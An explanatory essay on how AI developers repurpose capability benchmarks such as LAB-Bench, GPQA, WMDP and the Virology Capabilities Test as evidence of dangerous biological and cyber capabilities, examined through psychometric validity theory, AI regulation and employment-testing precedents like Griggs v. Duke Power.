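# Using Capability Benchmarks as Evidence of Dangerous AI Capabilities

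## Capability benchmarks and the release decisions they now inform

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare what AI models can do. Most benchmarks were first made for research. A laboratory publishes a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and other laboratories run their models on them, so everyone can see which model does better and how fast the field is moving. In recent years, the companies that train the most capable models have also cited the scores as evidence that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that would let the model, or a person using it, cause severe harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) names three dangers that the main developers track: biological risk, cyber risk and the automation of AI research.

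A score once used to rank models can therefore influence whether a model is released to the public, and with what restrictions. The test's makers often did not plan for that decision. Repurposing means using a test's scores for a decision that its makers neither designed nor validated it for.

The Language Agent Biology Benchmark, or LAB-Bench, is a test of biology research skills that has also been used to assess biological weapons risk. FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation that builds AI tools for biologists, released it in 2024. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the paper on its successor, describes the original as the first benchmark for "practical, real-world biological research tasks": finding papers, reading figures and tables, querying databases, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and handling DNA sequences. None of these tasks concerns weapons, but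 Anthropic used accuracy on LAB-Bench as part of its evidence when it assessed its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model for biological weapons risk, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For Claude Opus 4, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a "LAB-Bench subset" alongside a trial on acquiring bioweapons and a test of evading DNA synthesis screening. OpenAI rewrote the protocol questions in its own open-ended form.

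Laurent and colleagues cite the system cards of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, among other sources, to show how much models have improved on LAB-Bench. A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests its staff ran on it. Biologists are thus measuring progress with the same kind of score that safety teams use to measure hazard.

The practice has a reasonable basis, since someone trying to make a virus needs many of the same skills as an honest biologist, and a model that does very badly on ordinary bench problems will probably be little help with illicit ones. But specialists in psychological and educational testing hold that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, so evidence that supports LAB-Bench as a measure of research assistance does not automatically support it as a measure of weapons risk.

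### How a score reaches a release decision

Developers link capability benchmarks to release decisions through safety frameworks, which are published rules that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. METR counted twelve developers with such frameworks in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats a capability threshold as a rule for accepting risk, under which a developer may go ahead if the model falls below the threshold or if adequate safeguards are in place.

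The thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as METR quotes it, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy them. OpenAI's "High" threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Both depend on uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with the other resources available to them. Neither definition includes a test score, so someone has to infer what a novice could do from a percentage of correct answers, and the frameworks leave much of that inference to judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a procedure for turning the developers' varied wording into numerical floors that an auditor could check.

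Staff produce a benchmark score, such as one on LAB-Bench, roughly as follows. They choose which version of the model to test, what instructions to give it and which tools it may use, then give it the questions. Using prompting, tools or extra training to bring out a model's best performance on a test is called elicitation, and METR found commitments on it in seven of the twelve frameworks. A program then marks the answers and calculates the share that are correct. For multiple-choice questions it only has to match a letter, which is a large part of the format's appeal.

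The resulting percentage means very little on its own, so staff compare it with another score, such as that of human experts on the same questions or of an earlier model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a new model that does consistently worse on biology benchmarks than an older one the developer had already judged safe enough to release. Staff may instead use a cut score, the score that the developer treats as a sign that a threshold may have been reached. Explicit cut scores are fairly uncommon. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a survey of eight developers for the research organisation Epoch AI, credited Anthropic with concrete risk thresholds for its evaluations but found no clear ones for any evaluation from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

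The developer then considers the benchmark result alongside its other evidence. This may include red teaming, in which specialists spend days trying to get harmful help from the model, and trials in which volunteers attempt a planning task with and without the model. The developer uses this evidence to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold or, as with Claude Opus 4, whether it can still rule that out.

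Developers tend to publish their safety findings at the end of the process, when they release the model. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI still released the model, reporting that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. Crossing a threshold therefore need not prevent a release, but it changes the conditions for one.

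Those terms affect ordinary users. The trade publication R&D World reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but the public gets Fable, which passes flagged life-science queries to another model, Opus 5, while selected American organisations can get Mythos by invitation. Such filters also catch harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, and gives reading lab results and understanding symptoms as examples of questions that should now get through more often. Overestimating a model's danger sends harmless questions like these to a weaker model, and underestimating it has much worse consequences, so it matters a good deal what the tests behind the estimate measure.

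### What four tests were built to measure

LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which uses the benchmark for its original purpose, lists them as the research literature, figures, tables, supplementary material, databases, protocols, DNA and protein sequences, and a small, hard set of molecular cloning scenarios. Developers assessing biological risk mostly report scores on the protocol, sequence, cloning and figure questions. In the protocol questions, the model must find an error that the question writers put into a laboratory procedure.

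Laurent and colleagues acknowledge the compromises they made in LAB-Bench. They used multiple-choice answers to make grading easier. They pasted DNA sequences into the questions because the models of 2024 could not fetch them from a file or database, and they supplied the relevant figure, which a working scientist would have to find in a paper. LABBench2, with more than 1,900 tasks, removes many of these aids, and accuracy drops for every model and every family of tasks, with differences ranging from 26% to 46%. A high LAB-Bench score therefore depends considerably on how the questions are presented. Even LABBench2 leaves out physical laboratory work and the weeks of trial and error that real projects take.

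The protocol questions are also hard to interpret as evidence about weapons. Ho and Berg point out that the questions start from published procedures, and that a person with bad intentions can look up the correct version. Spotting a planted error in a public document may be a fair exercise for a research assistant but not much of an obstacle to anyone else.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) was built for research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check unaided. Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 as a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experiments of this kind test whether a non-expert can reach the right answer with an AI system's help, so they need questions with known answers that a clever non-expert cannot find alone, even with a search engine. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes Rein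 and colleagues' hope that the questions' difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". The questions were suitably difficult, at least in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending more than half an hour on each question with open access to the web.

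The qualities that made GPQA good for that experiment also made it a convenient test for models, and it became a standard measure of scientific reasoning, usually in the form of its 198 hardest questions, called GPQA Diamond. Its biology questions were then repurposed a second time, in charts of biological risk, although nobody wrote them with pathogens in mind. Ho and Berg, for example, plot them next to LAB-Bench and WMDP.

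GPQA Diamond has also become saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the final table from a testing company that has since stopped running new models on the test, lists the top two scores as 95.45% and 95.20%, a difference of about half a question out of 198.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge closer to the hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which cost over $200,000 to develop. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The team started from threat models, which describe step by step how an attacker might proceed, and asked what the attacker would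 need to know. Because they could not publish the most dangerous answers, they collected questions on knowledge that is a precursor to the sensitive material, closely related to it or a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything that fell under American export controls.

WMDP was designed and named as a proxy. Li and colleagues also intended it as a public target for research on unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Unlearning succeeds if the model scores low on WMDP and its scores on tests of general ability don't change, and the paper includes a method for achieving this. A test for unlearning should be open, quick to mark and broad, but it has less need to resemble the work of making a weapon. WMDP does not much resemble that work. Many of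 its questions struck Ho and Berg as a science quiz, and they suspect the unlearning purpose is the reason. Li and colleagues note that a model can have the knowledge but lack the reasoning to combine it into the steps that a weapon requires.

Unlike all of these, the Virology Capabilities Test was designed to assess dual-use ability, meaning skill that serves medicine and misuse alike. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its collaborators wrote it in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, on what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. The questions are meant to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratories pass on by example and seldom write down, and to have answers that nobody could find online. In the recommended format, the model must select every correct statement from a list and no others, which makes a lucky guess much less likely than on a multiple-choice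 question with four options. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas.

A developer can interpret this test's score with far fewer assumptions, because its makers had the same use in mind. Ho and Berg consider it substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, and I think few people comparing the questions would disagree.

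It is still a written test, so it doesn't measure whether a person can physically carry out the advice. Measuring that requires laboratory trials.

In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic described the test as saturated because scores had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, which left plenty of room for improvement. A developer that treats passing the expert average as saturation may retire a test that can still measure differences between models.

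### How much of the evidence consists of benchmarks

Ho and Berg counted benchmarks in the most recent model cards of the eight developers, defining a benchmark narrowly as closed-ended questions with automatic grading. Three developers published enough information to calculate a percentage, and each percentage comes from a single model card.

| Developer | Card | Biological risk evaluations | Benchmarks among them | Share |
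|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The totals are so small that a different way of counting can change the shares considerably. Ho and Berg treated the four LAB-Bench parts in Anthropic's card as one evaluation; counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share from 40% to about 54%. A higher share also doesn't mean more testing, since Anthropic ran as many benchmarks as Google DeepMind and supplemented them with more evidence of other kinds. Meta reported that it had tested Llama 4 for these risks but gave almost no detail. The survey found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had carried out such evaluations.

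The three most common public benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP, and by June 2025 all but the virology test were largely saturated. Ho and Berg find it understandable that developers keep using them, because they are easy to run and are the only evaluations in the set that allow numerical comparison across companies and over time. Outsiders can also read sample questions, whereas descriptions of the other evaluations often had too little detail to interpret. Overall, they concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but also no grounds for dismissing the possibility.

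The percentages from spring 2025 are a poor guide to the 2026 system cards, because the threshold in dispute has moved from the novice to the expert. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, the company's testing therefore concentrates on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The older kind of benchmark still appears in the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which mentions the Virology Capabilities Test as a CB-1 evaluation. But the most recently added automated test at the expert level that MCNAIR knew of, introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, was a task in designing RNA sequences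 rather than a multiple-choice quiz. For cyber risk, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

NVIDIA's risk framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), notes that few public benchmarks directly target the gravest risks and concludes that "existing benchmarks may need to be repurposed or combined". For example, MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, would need to be adapted to test for malicious code, while MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry data sets, could be used to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds. The document does not explain how to establish that an adapted test measures the new capability. NVIDIA says it is not currently developing frontier models, so the passage describes a method that has not yet informed a release decision.

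*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) quotes the NVIDIA passage and scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, it is hard to say what the cut score on any benchmark should be.

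### What the law requires

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, considering the criteria in Annex XIII. These include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use, as well as the number of parameters, the training data, the computation and the number of users.

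The Act does not name a benchmark or set a passing score in these provisions. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a benchmark can help to classify a model under Article 51 even if none of its questions are about weapons. Classification brings further duties, including model evaluation and the mitigation of systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which is closer to the frameworks described above. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, signatories are expected to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

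California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute leaves the choice of tests to the company. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. A framework that specifies a benchmark and a cut score may therefore give the state something much more definite to enforce than one that refers only to "meaningful" assistance.

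## Why validity belongs to the use of a score

Psychologists and education researchers have argued for about a century over what a test score entitles anyone to conclude. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the current US consensus in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition dates from 2014. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the three bodies' committee to revise it, and AERA and NCME were still inviting their members' comments in 2026. The Standards deal with tests that people take, and they do not bind AI companies. But anyone who wants to act on a benchmark score must also decide what the score entitles them to conclude, which is the problem the Standards were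 written to address.

The 2014 edition defines validity as how strongly theory and evidence back a particular interpretation of the scores for the use someone proposes to make of them. Shepard (2016) stresses in *Evaluating test validity* that this definition makes interpretation and use a single idea.

The 2014 edition calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect, because people can interpret the same score in several ways and the evidence for one interpretation may not support another. For example, a school that uses a mathematics achievement test to assign pupils to a course assumes that a pupil with a given score will benefit from that course. If the school uses the test to award a diploma, it assumes that the pupil has mastered a curriculum. A university that uses it for admissions assumes that the pupil will probably cope with university mathematics. A pupil might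 well have mastered the curriculum and still fail at university, so evidence that the score shows mastery of the curriculum doesn't establish that it predicts success at university. On this account, the claim that LAB-Bench is valid is incomplete unless it specifies what the score is supposed to show and what someone will do on the basis of it.

### From correlations to interpretations

In 1927, the psychometrician Truman Kelley defined validity more simply, as whether a test "really measures what it purports to measure". *Values in Psychometrics* quotes his definition alongside newer ones still in use. For the next few decades, testers mostly judged a test by the correlation between its scores and some outside criterion, such as later job performance, according to Shepard (1993) in *Evaluating Test Validity*. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates".

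A correlation can arise for incidental reasons, though. Shepard repeats an example from Robert Guion, in which people with longer arms packed faster on an assembly line, but only because everyone had been seated at an arbitrary distance from the materials. Moving the chairs would presumably have removed the advantage. And for attributes such as anxiety or intelligence, there is no outside performance that everyone accepts as the standard for checking a test.

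Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took up that second problem in 1955. They used the word "construct" for an attribute that a test is intended to measure but that nobody can observe directly. They argued that validating a measure of a construct is much like testing a scientific theory. Researchers state how the construct should relate to behaviour and to other constructs, then check whether the scores follow the predicted pattern. If they don't, either the test or the theory is flawed. At first, construct validity was only one of several types of validity, and testers could choose the type that suited their test.

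Cronbach widened the idea in 1971. "One validates, not a test, but an interpretation of data", he wrote, and the data included how testers had prepared the examinees and given the test. Every use of a test involves some interpretation, so the reasoning Cronbach and Meehl developed for hidden traits now also applied to driving tests and spelling tests. Cronbach complained that some validation programmes were "haphazard accumulations of data", and wanted researchers to begin by clearly stating the interpretation they proposed.

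In a 1989 handbook chapter, Samuel Messick added actions to the definition of validity. He defined it as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take because of them. In a later article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he criticised the older division into content, criterion and construct validity for treating the three as substitutes for one another and for neglecting values and the social consequences of testing. Specialists still disagree about whether consequences belong in validity at all.

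In a dense chapter of about a hundred pages, Messick describes validation as a process that never ends, as other writers on the subject do. Shepard thought practitioners took this as permission to stop early. Test manuals mentioned a little of every kind of evidence without weighing any of it.

### Kane's chain from performance to decision

Michael Kane wanted to give testers a way to choose which evidence to collect. Testers at the time had detailed instructions for carrying out validity studies but very little guidance on which studies to do. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) compares them to a pilot who tells the passengers that the compass and radio are dead and the plane is lost, but that a strong tail wind means they are making excellent time. He worried that people would pick whatever evidence was easiest to get and treat it as a complete answer.

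Kane's remedy is to write out the reasoning that leads from test scores to a conclusion, including the assumptions, and then to look for evidence on the weakest parts. The 1990 report calls this reasoning the "interpretive argument" and the case for believing it the "validity argument". Neither is much use without the other, and a validity argument can be thought of as the whole chain of inferences with the evidence for each link. In Kane's later version of the approach, the chain usually has four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

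Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students. Those at or above a cut score go straight into calculus, and those below it take a remedial algebra course first.

*Scoring* turns what a student did into a number. It depends on a correct answer key, a marking rule that gives credit for the right things, and normal test conditions. If people mark the answers, the college also needs to know that they apply the intended criteria and are not swayed by things such as neat handwriting.

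*Generalisation* takes the college from this set of questions on this day to how the student would do on similar questions on other days. Kane points out that we say "John got a 60 on the placement test" and leave out that he took it on May 6 in auditorium B and that Professor Jones marked it, because we assume that another date, room or marker would have done just as well. Statisticians can estimate how much these things matter. The luck of the draw among questions is the easiest part to calculate. If right-or-wrong questions are a random sample from a large pool, and a student could answer a proportion *p* of the pool, the standard error of the student's score on *n* questions is

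√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a student who knows 70% of the pool, the standard error is about 7 percentage points on a 40-question test. If the college sets the cut score at 65%, roughly one such student in five will fall below it because of an unlucky selection of questions. With 160 questions, the standard error falls to under 4 points. Kane concedes that real test questions are hardly ever a random sample of anything, and therefore sees no sharp boundary between generalisation and the next inference.

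*Extrapolation* goes from performance on the test to performance in the world, which here means using algebra to solve calculus problems over a whole term. Answering multiple-choice questions in one sitting differs from that in ways that might matter. The college could study how students use algebra in calculus, or admit students with a range of scores and see how they do. A correlation between test scores and calculus grades would be of limited help in choosing the cut score, because the college couldn't tell from it alone what grade to expect from a student with a particular score. The 2014 committee recommends using regression equations for this and reporting how widely results vary around the prediction.

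A strong correlation is not always necessary, either. Shepard notes that a written driving test might not predict safety records among licensed drivers, since everyone with a licence has already passed it. Above a certain minimum, knowing more of the rules may not make a driver safer.

*Decision* is the step from a prediction to an action, and most of its assumptions go unstated. Kane lists several for the algebra test. The remedial course must teach the missing algebra, and completing it must improve students' chances in calculus. Students above the cut score must have little to gain from the remedial course. The college also assumes that the remedial course is a better use of money than redesigning the calculus course to suit everyone.

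This link needs its own evidence. Suppose that 40% of students just below the cut score would pass calculus if the college let them in directly, compared with 75% of those well above it. The test then predicts success quite well. But suppose also that only 35% of the low scorers pass after taking the remedial course, perhaps because they have lost momentum or the course is poor. Placement has made them worse off, even though the scores and the prediction are sound. Cronbach asked for this comparison between treatments in 1971. Colleges seem to get such decisions wrong fairly often. *Validity Argument for Assessment Development* (2018), an article on Canadian mathematics placement, cites American research suggesting that placement tests may wrongly send close to a quarter of students to remedial mathematics.

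Kane expects the faults in most arguments to be doubtful or hidden assumptions, since errors in logic are easier to spot and fix. Strong evidence for one step in an argument does not support the other steps. For example, a college could spend years perfecting its question pool without learning whether the remedial course works.

### One mathematics test, three uses

The 2014 committee gives a similar example of a change in use. It writes that evidence supporting the use of a mathematics achievement test to place students in later courses does not permit anyone to infer validity for other purposes, such as promotion or teacher evaluation. A school could use Kane's links to work out which evidence would still apply to a new use.

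Suppose a school starts using its placement test to decide which pupils move up to the next year. The answer key is still correct, and most of what the school knows about the consistency of scores still holds, although it needs to check their precision around the new cut score. The first serious problem is extrapolation. For placement, the questions had to cover the algebra the next course requires. For promotion, the school wants to know whether a pupil has learned this year's material, and the committee considers it appropriate to limit such a test to what pupils have had an opportunity to learn. A question on a topic the class never reached is reasonable for placement, since a pupil who doesn't know the topic will struggle in calculus whether or not the gap is the pupil's fault, but getting it wrong would be a poor reason to hold the pupil back a year. The decision link also needs new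 evidence that repeating a year helps weak students, because the school's existing evidence is about a remedial course.

Using the scores to evaluate teachers changes much more, and almost nothing except the marking of each paper stays the same. The school is now measuring the teacher, and it has to combine pupils' scores into an average or a gain over the year. Generalisation needs new evidence because this year's 25 pupils are a small sample of those the teacher might have taught, and adding questions to the test does not enlarge that sample. The extrapolation is from a class's results to the quality of the teaching, so the school has to account for other explanations, such as what the pupils already knew in September and which of them had private tutors. The school also needs a reason to think that rewarding or dismissing teachers on this basis improves teaching.

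The amount of new work therefore depends on how early in the chain the change begins. A school that tests the same pupils on the same skills and uses the scores for a similar decision has little new work to do.

The committee asks for particular care over content when someone uses an existing test for a new purpose. For instance, a survey designed to compare achievement across states may properly include topics that many schools neglect, because policymakers want to know about the neglect. Similarly, LAB-Bench's questions made sense as a sample of the work biologists might give an AI assistant, but a safety team has to check separately whether they are a sensible sample of the work a would-be attacker would need done.

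### Measuring too little, and measuring something else

*Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test fails to capture important parts of the construct. The committee's example is a test meant to measure anxiety comprehensively that records only physiological reactions. A person whose anxiety takes the form of constant worry could get a low score.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. When a mathematics test presents its problems in long English paragraphs, pupils who are still learning English lose marks because of their reading, so some of the difference between their scores and their classmates' has nothing to do with mathematics. Shepard describes the same problem in written tests of mechanical aptitude, which can depend too heavily on reading comprehension. Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise scores,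 for example when a pupil has already seen the passage used in a reading test.

A single test can have both faults, and whether a feature is a fault depends on what the score is used for. Demanding vocabulary is appropriate in a test for newspaper editors, but in a test for a job that requires only basic literacy, it adds irrelevant variance and may exclude people who would do the work well. Similarly, LAB-Bench includes no physical laboratory work. This is not a defect if the construct is skill with papers, databases and sequences, but it is a large gap if the construct is the ability to help someone produce a virus. The benchmark's multiple-choice format also lets a model gain marks by eliminating implausible options, which are absent from real laboratory problems.

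Testers look for these faults by comparing the test with a fuller measure that is impractical for everyday use. Shepard suggests checking a written test of children's reading comprehension by interviewing some of the children or asking them to retell the story. If the results differ, the test is probably measuring something unintended or missing something important. Such checks are worthwhile because, as Shepard observes, careful construction has repeatedly failed to ensure that a test measures what its makers intended.

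### Who has to supply the evidence

Under Standard 1.4, if someone interprets a score for a use that nobody has validated, "it is incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation". The user has to provide a rationale and, if necessary, collect new evidence. The committee says that the amount of new evidence depends on experience with similar uses and on how relevant the existing data are. A user may be able to rely on earlier studies, but has to explain why they apply.

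The Standards divide the remaining work between the test developer, who writes the test, and the test user, who acts on the scores. The developer should state how people are meant to interpret and use the scores, describe the construct, and provide evidence for the uses it recommends. It should also warn people when nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation, or when the evidence contradicts one. The user is ultimately responsible for judging whether the evidence holds in its own setting. In the committee's example of a kindergarten readiness test, the developer must show that the scores reflect readiness skills, while the school district must defend using them to decide which children to admit.

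These terms are slightly confusing when applied to AI, because the company that develops a model is usually the *user* of the benchmark. When Anthropic cited LAB-Bench in a biological risk assessment, FutureHouse was the test developer and Anthropic the test user, so under Standard 1.4 Anthropic would have had to justify the new interpretation. OpenAI also took on some of the test developer's duties when it rewrote the protocol questions, since the committee holds that interpretations of a revised test need to be validated again.

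This division is reasonable for AI benchmarks. An academic group that publishes a set of questions cannot foresee every decision in which its scores will be used. The company knows which decision it faces and has the unreleased model and the money for further studies. It also benefits from a favourable interpretation, so outsiders have a reason to want its justification in writing.

This burden is harder for a company to meet than for a college. The college can admit some low-scoring students to calculus and count how many fail. A company can't check a weapons benchmark by giving people a model and counting the weapons they make, so its evidence for extrapolation has to come from safer substitutes, which also need to be justified. The committee accepts less data where data are costly to collect, but says that higher stakes may call for higher standards of evidence. Both considerations apply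 to a release decision about a dangerous capability, and the Standards contain no formula for weighing one against the other.

### The rival view: validity as causation

Some theorists think the field was wrong to start treating validity as a property of interpretations and uses rather than of tests. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall, whether a nurse or a brewer is using the thermometer.

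Validity in this sense is a fact about the test and the attribute. People need evidence to discover that fact, but neither the evidence nor the intended use of the scores makes the test more or less valid. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) distinguish the question of what it means for a test to be valid from the questions of how we can know whether it is valid, how to investigate this, and when and how we should use the scores, the last of which they class as ethical. They complain that the question of meaning remains largely unanswered under the broad modern concept of validity.

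On this view, the algebra test measures algebra skill equally well in all three uses, provided that differences in skill cause students' answers to differ. A school that used the scores to judge teachers would be making a claim about another attribute, teaching quality, and would have to show that differences in teaching cause differences in class results. They very likely do, to some extent. Taken literally, the second condition is therefore fairly easy to satisfy, because it requires the attribute to cause some of the variation but doesn't limit how much comes from private tutors or earlier schooling. A test could be valid for teaching quality and still be far too contaminated by these other influences to use in deciding which teachers to dismiss.

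A company that repurposes a benchmark would still need new evidence under this definition, even though the definition seems to remove that need. If LAB-Bench's protocol questions measure a model's skill at finding errors in laboratory procedures, they will still measure it after a safety team adopts them. But the capability thresholds in safety frameworks are about uplift, which is not an attribute of the model alone. The company could argue that the scores respond to some property of the model that produces uplift, but it would then have to identify that property and show that it exists and causes the scores. Or it could treat the score as a predictor of uplift and show that the prediction is accurate. Borsboom and colleagues would not call evidence of predictive accuracy validity evidence, but the company would need it to use the score this way.

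The condition that the attribute must exist is itself hard to meet. "Biological weapons capability" may be a name for several abilities, such as recalling facts, planning experiments and explaining techniques to a beginner. If these abilities do not increase and decrease together, there may be no single quantity for a score to measure.

Borsboom and colleagues also want researchers to study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, and to spend less effort on how it correlates with other attributes. For a benchmark, this means finding out how a model arrives at its answers. A model that works through a procedure and notices that a step cannot succeed gets the same mark as one that remembers the published version and sees that a number has changed, although the two are using different abilities.

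Each side has a serious complaint about the other. Reviewing the handbook in which Kane later set out the approach at length, Borsboom found it somewhat unclear what Kane's chapter had to do with measurement in particular, since its methods could support any kind of interpretation of a score with any kind of justification. Borsboom has a point, because an insurer can make an excellent argument for using postcodes to predict car accidents even though a postcode doesn't measure driving skill. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues build on the causal view for a similar reason in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, where they argue that reserving the term "validity" for measurement makes the requirements for validity clearer and claims about it easier to interpret.

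Shepard replied in 2016 that a simple definition does not guarantee good decisions. A test can satisfy both causal conditions and still lead to bad ones, as an accurate algebra test does when the remedial course is useless. Shepard had complained in 1993 that researchers who start with the meaning of scores typically never reach the consequences of using them, and a definition that ends at measurement is unlikely to encourage them to go further. Cizek takes a position between the two in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015). Cizek agrees that the meaning of a score and the use of a test are separate concerns and that one word should not cover both, but still expects people to defend the use.

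The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi (2020) finds no consensus on what validity means and notes that the choice of definition can affect policy. The practical disagreement is narrower than the theoretical one. Shepard accepts that testers need a theory of how people produce their responses, and Ramminger and Jacobs (2024), in *Primacy of theory?*, conclude that sound measurement requires psychological theory under both Cronbach and Meehl's account and the causal account. For a release decision, the main danger is switching between definitions partway through the argument. A company might establish that a benchmark validly measures a modest skill, in the causal sense, and then cite its "validity" to support a conclusion about weapons. The company would still need evidence on uplift, whichever definition it started with.

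## Precedents from schools and hiring

Employers and education officials have repurposed tests for decades, usually because a respected test already existed and cost little to give. American courts, statisticians and psychologists have examined some of these new uses closely, but similar scrutiny of AI benchmarks is still rare.

### General ability tests in hiring

The Duke Power Company ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it openly kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965. That same day, the company began requiring new employees outside Labor to have a high school diploma and pass two commercial tests. A few months later, it let existing employees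 without a diploma move to better departments if they passed the tests.

One of the tests, the Wonderlic, was supposed to measure general intelligence, and the other, the Bennett, covered mechanical comprehension. Neither was meant to show whether someone could learn a particular job. The company set its pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

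Thirteen of the Black employees sued the company. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the company had adopted the requirements without meaningful study of how they related to job performance. A vice-president had testified that the company adopted them because it judged they would improve the overall quality of the workforce. Employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions. In an earlier case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

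The Court held that an employer whose test disproportionately excludes Black workers must show that it relates to the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. A test has to measure "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract". Duke Power had pointed out that the Act expressly permits "any professionally developed ability test". Burger found this was not enough, citing EEOC guidance that a test is not justified just because experts prepared it. A company that defends a benchmark in a safety assessment by citing the reputation of the researchers who wrote it is making much the same argument.

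Duke Power had never checked whether its tests predicted job performance, so the ruling does not show that they failed to do so. The promotion figures that Burger cited covered about 16 months at one small plant, so they are weak evidence either way.

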